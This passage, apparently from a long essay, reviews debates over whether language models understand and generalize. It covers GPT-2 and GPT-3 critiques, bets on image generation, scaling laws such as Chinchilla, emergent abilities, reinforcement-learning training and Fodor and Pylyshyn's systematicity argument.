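Radford and colleagues also checked for copying by searching the training text for every run of eight words in the tests. On average, about 3% of the runs appeared there. When they removed every overlapping passage from the last-word test, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. This rules out verbatim copying as the main explanation, though the search would miss paraphrases.

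These results bear on the objection that each network does only one task. Minsky had pointed out that an ordinary computer, unlike a network, can load another program. With GPT-2, the prompt served as the program. When Radford and colleagues left out "TL;DR:", the summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so those few characters did switch the network to a different task. GPT-2 still only predicted words, but that is not much of a limit if predicting words includes translating and answering questions.

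GPT-2 was weaker evidence that a network could do many tasks well. Its makers called its summaries "rudimentary" and said its performance without further training was far from usable. Every task had to take the form of text. The makers also found that larger versions did better on most tasks, and researchers soon began to measure the effect of size systematically.

### Did it know what it was writing about?

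Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought that GPT-2 had started to learn about the world. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, published the week after the announcement, he argued that a model of language has to include a model of what the language is about. OpenAI had given GPT-2 a sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, from *The Lord of the Rings*, attack some orcs. GPT-2 continued with a battle, brought in Aragorn and Gandalf, and had the heroes make speeches after winning. It also wrote that Gimli was among the first to charge and, a few lines later, that he had taken no part in the fight.

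Alexander compared this to a dream. He thinks the brain is largely a prediction machine that the senses correct while we are awake and that runs freely when we sleep. Some machine-learning researchers told him that Boltzmann machines also "dream" as part of their training. GPT-2 has no such phase, and he also offered a more mundane explanation, that any weak predictor may sound like this.

A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 merely blended up the internet. In a post read aloud on the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander responded by describing a series of plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the next changes a few words, and another changes more. He argued that pattern matching comes in degrees, and that at the far end we call it understanding. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks "it's only pattern matching" settles the matter,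 but it doesn't show how far along that range GPT-2 was.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin thought readers were judging GPT-2 too generously. The samples OpenAI had selected from many looked normal when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she found a species with one distinctive horn that had four horns in the next sentence, and a morning mist that cleared as the day turned to dusk. A sample about Spanish history, which interested her, struck her as obviously absurd, while one about video games, which didn't, seemed fine. Some people she knew couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look.

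Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers "on autopilot", and that careful reasoning was mostly beyond the machine learning of the time. If she is right, fluent text is poor evidence of general intelligence, and sceptics were right to ask for better evidence. But on her account, people also seem to do a good deal of their reading and conversation without much reasoning.

Marcus looked for better evidence by giving GPT-2 the start of a simple story and checking whether it kept track of what happened. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he described two trophies on a table and then added another. GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. It could continue "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but it continued the same prompt with "Creole"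 for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg. Its answers also changed from one try to the next. GPT-2 got about 20.6% right on a small benchmark that Marcus created.

Marcus granted that GPT-2's sentences were nearly always grammatical and stayed on topic, and that nobody had programmed in any grammar or facts. He thought this made it a good experiment on an old philosophical dispute, whether minds need built-in knowledge or can learn nearly everything from experience. GPT-2 had started with almost no knowledge and was then trained on a vast amount of text. Marcus judged that the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

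Marcus disagreed with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding", since people constantly understand sentences they didn't predict. That's true of people, but his trophy example supports Sutskever, because nobody can reliably predict the number of trophies without working out that there are three.

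But a network can predict quite well without doing this. Suppose that one word in a thousand depends on keeping count of something, and that a model gives the right number a probability of only 10% when it could have given it 100%. Its perplexity over the whole text is then only about 0.2% higher. Training therefore rewards grammar and style long before it rewards counting. That would explain why GPT-2's writing was so fluent and so confused, but it leaves open whether a better predictor would have the same problem.

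A blogger who works in AI also defended GPT-2, but was more interested in what it meant for linguistics. Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* had reviewed 21 networks that tried to learn the English past tense, a tiny part of grammar. Most did badly, and Marcus argued that the ones that succeeded were applying rules to symbols, sometimes without their designers noticing. GPT-2 got the past tense right, along with agreement between nouns and verbs, nested clauses, and the style of particular authors. The blogger reasoned that either such a network does combine phrases by something like rules, although nobody wrote them in, or writing well doesn't require such rules. Linguists would learn something new either way. The first possibility would also fit the view of the implementationists, who had always said that a successful network would turn out to be processing symbols.

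This seems to me the part of the dispute where GPT-2 taught the most.

GPT-2 refuted any claim that a network couldn't learn English grammar from text alone. It is weaker evidence about how children learn grammar. When the blogger tested GPT-2 on invented words, as psychologists do with children, the results were mixed.

### The same questions, two years later

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, Alexander gave Marcus's prompts to the latest version. Its answers now gave three trophies, four cookies, and Greek as the language of the speaker from Mykonos. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, he judged that the new version got five to seven right, depending on how strictly they were marked. He also tried a similar question alongside each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's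 examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

Some of the remaining failures were debatable. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans don't usually tell each other they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess for the next word. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

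Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had meanwhile published new failures, this time by the original GPT-3. In one prompt, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Alexander gave six of these prompts to the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He saw a cycle in which critics publish failures, a bigger model fixes them, and the critics find new ones.

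He summed up the pattern as "size solves flubs", but only the first comparison supports this well. Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers. The improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT may be due more to this extra training than to size.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He denied that the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, had gone away. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of such failures in GPT-4 within a day.

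Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, he said the real question was why anyone should expect the improvement to stop short of human level. By an estimate he admitted was irresponsible, the brain is 100,000 times the size of GPT-2 and 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the failures of the smaller networks are weak evidence about what a brain-sized one could do. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody concludes from such wrong answers that five-year-olds lack some essential part of the mind. He thought that pattern matching becomes a world model when it goes deep enough, but gave himself only about a 50% chance of being right.

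The comparison with a child is a good argument against the claim that silly mistakes prove a faculty is missing, but it doesn't show that the child and GPT-3 made their mistakes for the same reasons.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the two sides were confusing the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does with the question of whether enlarging such networks is the way to build better AI. A network could do well at language and still be a bad theory of the mind, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. As evidence that people don't work like GPT-3, he cited not only its blunders but also its training, which took the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children need three years. He added that a half-trained GPT doesn't produce anything like baby talk. On the second question, he doubted that larger models would stop blundering.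 He also said that fixing the blunders wouldn't bring them closer to general intelligence, a phrase he considers meaningless because there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

Separating the questions is useful, because better answers from GPT-3 could not settle a debate about children. Pinker's argument about goals is less convincing. A network that pursued a great many goals in a great many environments would meet the broad reading of general intelligence, whether or not he accepted the term. He also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show off, but within a few years people were using its successors for both.

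### What a retest can show

Retests of Marcus's prompts show that some failures were not permanent limits of this kind of network, because later networks of the same kind avoid them. This matters because critics had offered the failures as a reason to invest in something else. But the retests are a poor way to measure how much a model has improved.

Davis noticed that Alexander used only questions the old model had got wrong, which is the main flaw in Alexander's method. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, at random, would fail about 50 of 100 questions. If someone published those failures and asked them again, the same model would get about 25 right, and would seem to have improved from 0% to 50%. GPT-2's answers did vary from one try to the next, so this could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. If GPT-2 had a 20.6% chance of getting each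 of the nine prompts right, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would get five or more right only about 2% of the time.

The second comparison is less reliable. Davis reran all of the roughly 150 questions that he and Marcus had put to GPT-3. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers but did worse on some questions, and he found much less improvement than Alexander had.

Selection distorts the critics' numbers too. Marcus and Davis designed their questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. They acknowledged that the resulting success rate was meaningless. Their examples show what kinds of failures occur, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

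Leakage is harder to deal with because, as Marcus noted, OpenAI kept its training data secret, so his published examples might have ended up in it. Alexander's similar questions partly guard against this, since a memorized answer about cookies wouldn't help with other objects. A better test would use new questions, ask both models each one several times, and publish every answer.

In a 2025 comment exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that adding training data alone would not solve reasoning or stop models from making things up, and that this still seemed true. A reader answered that current models handled all the old GPT-2 examples. By then, developers had added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The improvement therefore counts against the view that such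 networks can't do these things, but doesn't show that scaling alone was enough.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander's original post was about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that drew pictures from descriptions and often gave features to the wrong object. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. This is a visual form of the doubt about combining concepts, and it is close to Minsky's complaint that something has to assign each feature to the right object. A reader, Vitor, thought solving this problem would take a real model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 a program would draw at least three of five such descriptions exactly right, with ten attempts at each.

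| Date | Program | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Alexander first claimed victory far too early, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three successes for Imagen, which refused to draw people and drew robots instead. Readers protested, and the staff of Surge AI, a company that checks AI output, accepted only one. They found, among other things, that the robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer and that its red basketball was orange. Edwin Chen, who ran the company, later asked in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* how well the bet measured the understanding of images.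 The bet used only five descriptions, so one strict judge could change the result.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reported that ChatGPT 4o had got all five prompts right at the first attempt, and the agreed referee, a writer known as Gwern, confirmed that he had won the bet. Alexander then tried a harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key, and the program couldn't get it quite right. He suspected that it was like a person trying to hold too much in mind at once, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

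In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but not that programs had mastered putting parts together. The five descriptions had been public for three years, and a company could have trained on them. He asked the same program for a row of characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

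Leakage can't be the whole explanation for the five successes, because Marcus himself reports that the program correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Most of the failures he reports came from prompts for things that pictures hardly ever show, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs. A later program, ChatGPT Images 2.0, had similar trouble. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked it for a spider without its left front leg, and it left out the wrong leg.

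## Measurements of how ability grows with scale

Alexander based his slogan "size solves flubs" on a handful of prompts, given to models that differed in more than size. Isolating the effect of size requires training many networks in the same way, changing only the number of weights and the amount of data, and measuring each one. By 2020 connectionists were spending millions of dollars studying this effect, which Minsky had accused them of neglecting.

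### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They scored each model by its loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity. A model that is in effect choosing between seven equally likely tokens has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

The loss followed a power law in the number of weights. With enough data, each doubling of the weights cut the loss by about 5%. The loss followed similar laws as data and computing power grew. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of the 48-layer GPT-2.

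Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, some with 16 billion weights, and fitted one formula to all of them:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can say for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

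| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 1.5 billion | 10 billion | 0.308 | 0.651 | 2.65 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

According to the formula, Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, had too many weights and was trained on too little text for the computing power used. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power, a quarter of the weights and over four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Because the prediction came before the model, this is better evidence than a curve drawn through old results.

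Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised that a model trained with ten times the computing power should have 5.5 times the weights but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both by about the same factor, a little over three. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's group had kept the same for long and short runs, which made the short runs perform worse than they could have.

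The constants also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the DeepMind group confirmed, and that rounding had made the printed constants less accurate. Their estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. These give losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.59 for the small example, close to the earlier predictions. The estimated room for improvement changes more, with Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor, down from 0.25 with the old constants.

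The floor also depends on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on another collection of web pages and got a floor of about 1.87. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the models used to fit it. The laws are therefore good for planning the next model but much less reliable for predicting one a million times larger. The practical advice has held up better, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) again found that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant as budgets grow.

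### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI built GPT-3 between those two studies, and its loss fell roughly as Kaplan's group had predicted. It was surprisingly good at picking up a task from examples in its prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) with made-up word puzzles that were unlikely to be in the training text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with a stray symbol or space between each pair of letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

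| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the stray symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Read a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

No weights changed between the columns. The network had somehow learned, from predicting text, to use examples.

GPT-3 could also add. It got every two-digit sum in the test right, 80% of the three-digit sums, and about a quarter of the four-digit sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a calculating mistake that a stored table of sums would not produce.

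Brown and colleagues also ran a test much like Marcus's "schmister". They told GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru" was a Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about one that an uncle had given as a gift. They tried only a few such words, but a definition was enough for GPT-3 to use them in a sentence.

It is less clear how far this answers the doubt about whether neural networks can learn new things. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. It also loses whatever it picks up from the prompt once that text is no longer in its input.

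In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took GPT-3 as support for an old connectionist idea, that "intelligence is 'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale nobody had yet reached. In the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train bigger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. In the weak form, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece then scales.

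Gwern's argument for the strong form starts from the fact that glaring mistakes, like GPT-2's in counting, barely raise a model's average error. Guessing "he" or "she" at random adds less than 0.02 bits per character. People predict text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern reasoned that by the time a model's error is that low, it has already made the easy gains from spelling and grammar, and the remaining gains require knowledge of causes, motives and logic.

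Gwern admits that this argument had always felt to him like a magic trick. It is about what a near-perfect predictor would have to know, and it doesn't establish that training would ever produce one. There might not be enough text, or the model might keep learning trivia forever. GPT-3 persuaded him because he had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion weights, and they hadn't. He acknowledged that nobody could predict which abilities the next drop in loss would bring.

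### Why a lower loss doesn't say which abilities appear

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so a model can lower it just by getting better at predicting details such as football scores. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on how task scores depend on loss and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. The link between loss and ability is tighter when the training text stays the same, and work reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that it then holds even across different network designs.

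Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Arithmetic was one of their examples. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got about half of the two-digit sums right and under 10% of everything harder, while the full model did much better.

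Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%. Wei and colleagues had already partly conceded this, since on six of their tasks the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still near zero.

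Right-or-wrong marking can't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced it on multiple-choice exams with the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell to a certain point, then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small network many times from different random starting weights. Even on a smooth measure of error, the networks fell into separate groups, some able to do the task and some not. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), small language models acquired abilities abruptly when they learned which earlier words to draw on.

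These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. If the share of networks that learn a skill rises gradually with size, from one in ten small networks to nine in ten large ones, then individual networks can show a sudden jump while the average over many networks or many skills rises smoothly. Broad exams average over many skills, which would explain why a re-analysis of thousands of models, described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

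The most useful example for judging the sceptics' case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because it reads only from left to right. Chinchilla failed too. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and also reads only from left to right, then scored above chance, so size, rather than architecture, had limited the earlier models.

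### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Up to 2024 the main way to improve a language model was to train a bigger one on more text. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025. Simplified, it goes like this:

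1. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes, say, 16 solutions, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks the final answers. Suppose four are right.
3. Each solution gets a score relative to the group's average of 0.25. The right ones get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.
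5. The model moves on to the next problem.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to solve problems, and its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. During training, the model's chains of thought grew much longer and it began to recheck its steps. The rechecking weakens LeCun's objection that errors must accumulate in a long chain.

Developers can now spend computing power in two more ways, by giving a model more practice through reinforcement learning and by letting it write longer answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with both, though each further gain required multiplying the computation, much as in the older scaling laws.

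In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether the practice teaches models anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and found that, with enough attempts, a model solved at least as many problems before the practice as after it. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Practice may then raise the 2% to 60% without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

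This seriously weakens the claim that such models learn to reason from scratch. It matters less for general intelligence in the broad sense, since an accountant who is right once in fifty attempts is not competent. The result may also not hold when models are trained for much longer. AlphaZero started from random moves and ended up beating Stockfish, so practice with reliable feedback can in principle take a system far beyond its initial ability. The difficulty is getting that feedback, since a program can check a sum or run a piece of code but can't easily judge whether a business plan is wise.

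### The trend to late 2026

Single tests are poor at showing a long trend, because models soon score close to 100% on them. Epoch AI, the research organization where Besiroglu and colleagues did their replication, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness k, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results with

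expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Epoch fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27%, one at 140 50%, and one at 150 73%. Old and new models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
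| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. The faster growth roughly coincides with the new kind of training, though it began five months before o1 was on sale.

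The index is evidence that progress on tests has not slowed. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because it reduces everything to one number, leans towards subjects that are easy to mark, and includes tests that developers work hard to do well on. It also doesn't measure how much practice a model needed, which Chollet would ask about.

### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that scaling laws are observations, unlike the law of gravity, and may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. He repeated that the laws describe how well models predict words, which is not comprehension. He also saw signs that larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and toxic language. Others added that the supply of text is finite and that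 costs rise steeply. Together these points make a serious argument against relying on a trend that has no theory behind it.

Marcus was right that the scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend had to flatten eventually, and later corrections to the formula show how much its predictions depend on the way the curve is fitted to the data.

Within weeks, new results covered two of the measures he had listed as faltering, and only one had improved. Chinchilla was trained with the same computing power as Gopher but predicted text better. It was also much more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With ten examples in each prompt, Chinchilla got 66.7% right and Gopher 43.7%. Chinchilla was no less toxic, with an average toxicity score of 0.087 against Gopher's 0.081.

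The available estimates support the worry that training text will run out. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a network of 10 trillion weights should be trained on 216 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, and that developers would use them all by some point between 2026 and 2032. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as having new text, but that the benefit fades with more repetition. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage, since models write their own practice material, but only where something can check it.

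Improvement takes as much extra computation as the sceptics say. Under Kaplan's law for computing power, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Developers had been increasing the computation for their largest models four- or fivefold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes about nine years. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance had also been halving about every eight months. That saving came from better methods, so it can't count as a success for scale alone.

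Deep learning did not hit the wall that Marcus forecast. The systems at the top of Epoch's index in 2026 are still neural networks trained by backpropagation, and they are far ahead of those of 2022. Marcus has a stronger case against the specific method he was attacking, which was to add more data and more weights. In November 2024 Sutskever, who had championed that method at OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training, on text, had levelled off.

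In a rough comparison of OpenAI's results from early 2025, greater scale still helped a good deal, but the new training in long chains of thought helped much more. On the same mathematics competition, the general model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model yet, scored 36.7% without the new training. A small model that had received the training, o3-mini, scored 87.3%.

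Scaling kept helping for longer than most sceptics expected. But the strong scaling hypothesis claimed that scaling would be enough, and developers stopped testing that claim once they found a cheaper approach. No one has scaled up the 2020 recipe unchanged as far as 2026 budgets would allow.

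## Experiments on combining known parts in new ways

The more text a model has learned from, the harder it is to tell whether it can combine concepts or has seen the combination before. Researchers avoid this problem by training a network on data that leave out certain combinations, then testing it on the missing combinations. They designed many of these experiments to answer an argument from 1988.

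### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In that year Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionism is wrong about the mind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbolic structure explains this. If both thoughts are made of the same parts, a mind that has the parts and can put them together has both thoughts.
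3. A neural network may or may not be systematic. Nothing in the idea of units and weights prevents a network from handling one of the two thoughts and not the other.
4. Connectionism therefore doesn't explain why thought is systematic. A network could carry out the operations of a symbol system, but then the symbol system would provide the explanation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared learning a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Someone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, can form four sentences with "loves", including "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John".

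A network can work like the phrase book. It might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one who is loved". Having those two units doesn't give it a unit for "the girl as the one who loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that even animals do better. They were willing to bet that an animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

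The last step is the implementationists' view. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks might carry out thought without explaining it, just as a spreadsheet runs on transistors but its formula explains why it adds up a column. In *Systematicity redux*, Brian McLaughlin argued that connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by building a symbol system, in which case they have no rival theory.

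### Objections to each step

Some philosophers reject the first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Johnson argued that every careful definition of systematicity makes the claim either trivial or false. People also reason less cleanly than a symbol system would. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgments of logic, as it does in language models. For example, many people accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that a mind may have a systematic ability and still use it badly. An experiment reported in *Systematicity* supports them, since its human subjects generalized from structure alone and two common kinds of network did so less well.

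Kenneth Aizawa challenged the second step. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a symbol-processing machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but none of the three reversals. The machine builds its sentences from parts that keep their meaning, yet it isn't systematic, so symbolic structure doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

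Aizawa compared both theories to ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a special assumption to explain this. In Copernicus's system it follows from the fact that both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Aizawa thought that connectionists and their opponents both needed added assumptions, as Ptolemy did. Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity*, called the symbolic explanation "little more than a promissory note". Robert Hadley replied in *Explaining Systematicity* (1997) that Aizawa was using the wrong standard of explanation.

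The best defence of the second step is that symbol systems are systematic by default, though not guaranteed to be. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that a symbol system can have gaps, but say that someone has to add extra rules to create them, so the systematic version is simpler. This is plausible, but networks could be defended in a similar way if training also favours the simpler solution.

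David Chalmers objected to the third step that it proves too much. The brain is a neural network, so if networks cannot account for systematicity, people shouldn't be systematic either. Others tried to design networks that have the property. Paul Smolensky's proposal, the tensor product, stores who did what by multiplying two lists of numbers. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the lover's gives 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Mary as the loved one gives 2.4, −1.8, 0.8 and −0.6. Adding the two lists gives the network's whole record of "John loves Mary", with the verb left out:

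3, −1, 2, 1

To find the lover, the network multiplies the numbers in each half of the record by the lover's numbers and adds the results. The first half gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and (1, 2) is John. The loved one's numbers give (3, 1), which is Mary. The same method works on the different record for "Mary loves John", (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), although no single number in either record stands for John.

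Philosophers then disagreed about whether this was a real alternative to symbol systems or just another one. By 1994 there were many such models, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

That argument matters less for the question of general intelligence than it did to psychologists. A network that implements a symbol system is still a neural network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that such a network could behave systematically. But the third step is still a practical worry. If a network can just as well have gaps as behave systematically, training may leave some gaps.

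### SCAN

Anyone testing for gaps must decide how new a combination has to be. Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity, which *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) applies to current tests. A weakly systematic network can handle "Mary loves John" if it has already seen "Mary" as a subject and "John" as an object in other sentences. A quasi-systematic network can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic network can handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject in training, which comes closest to what people do.

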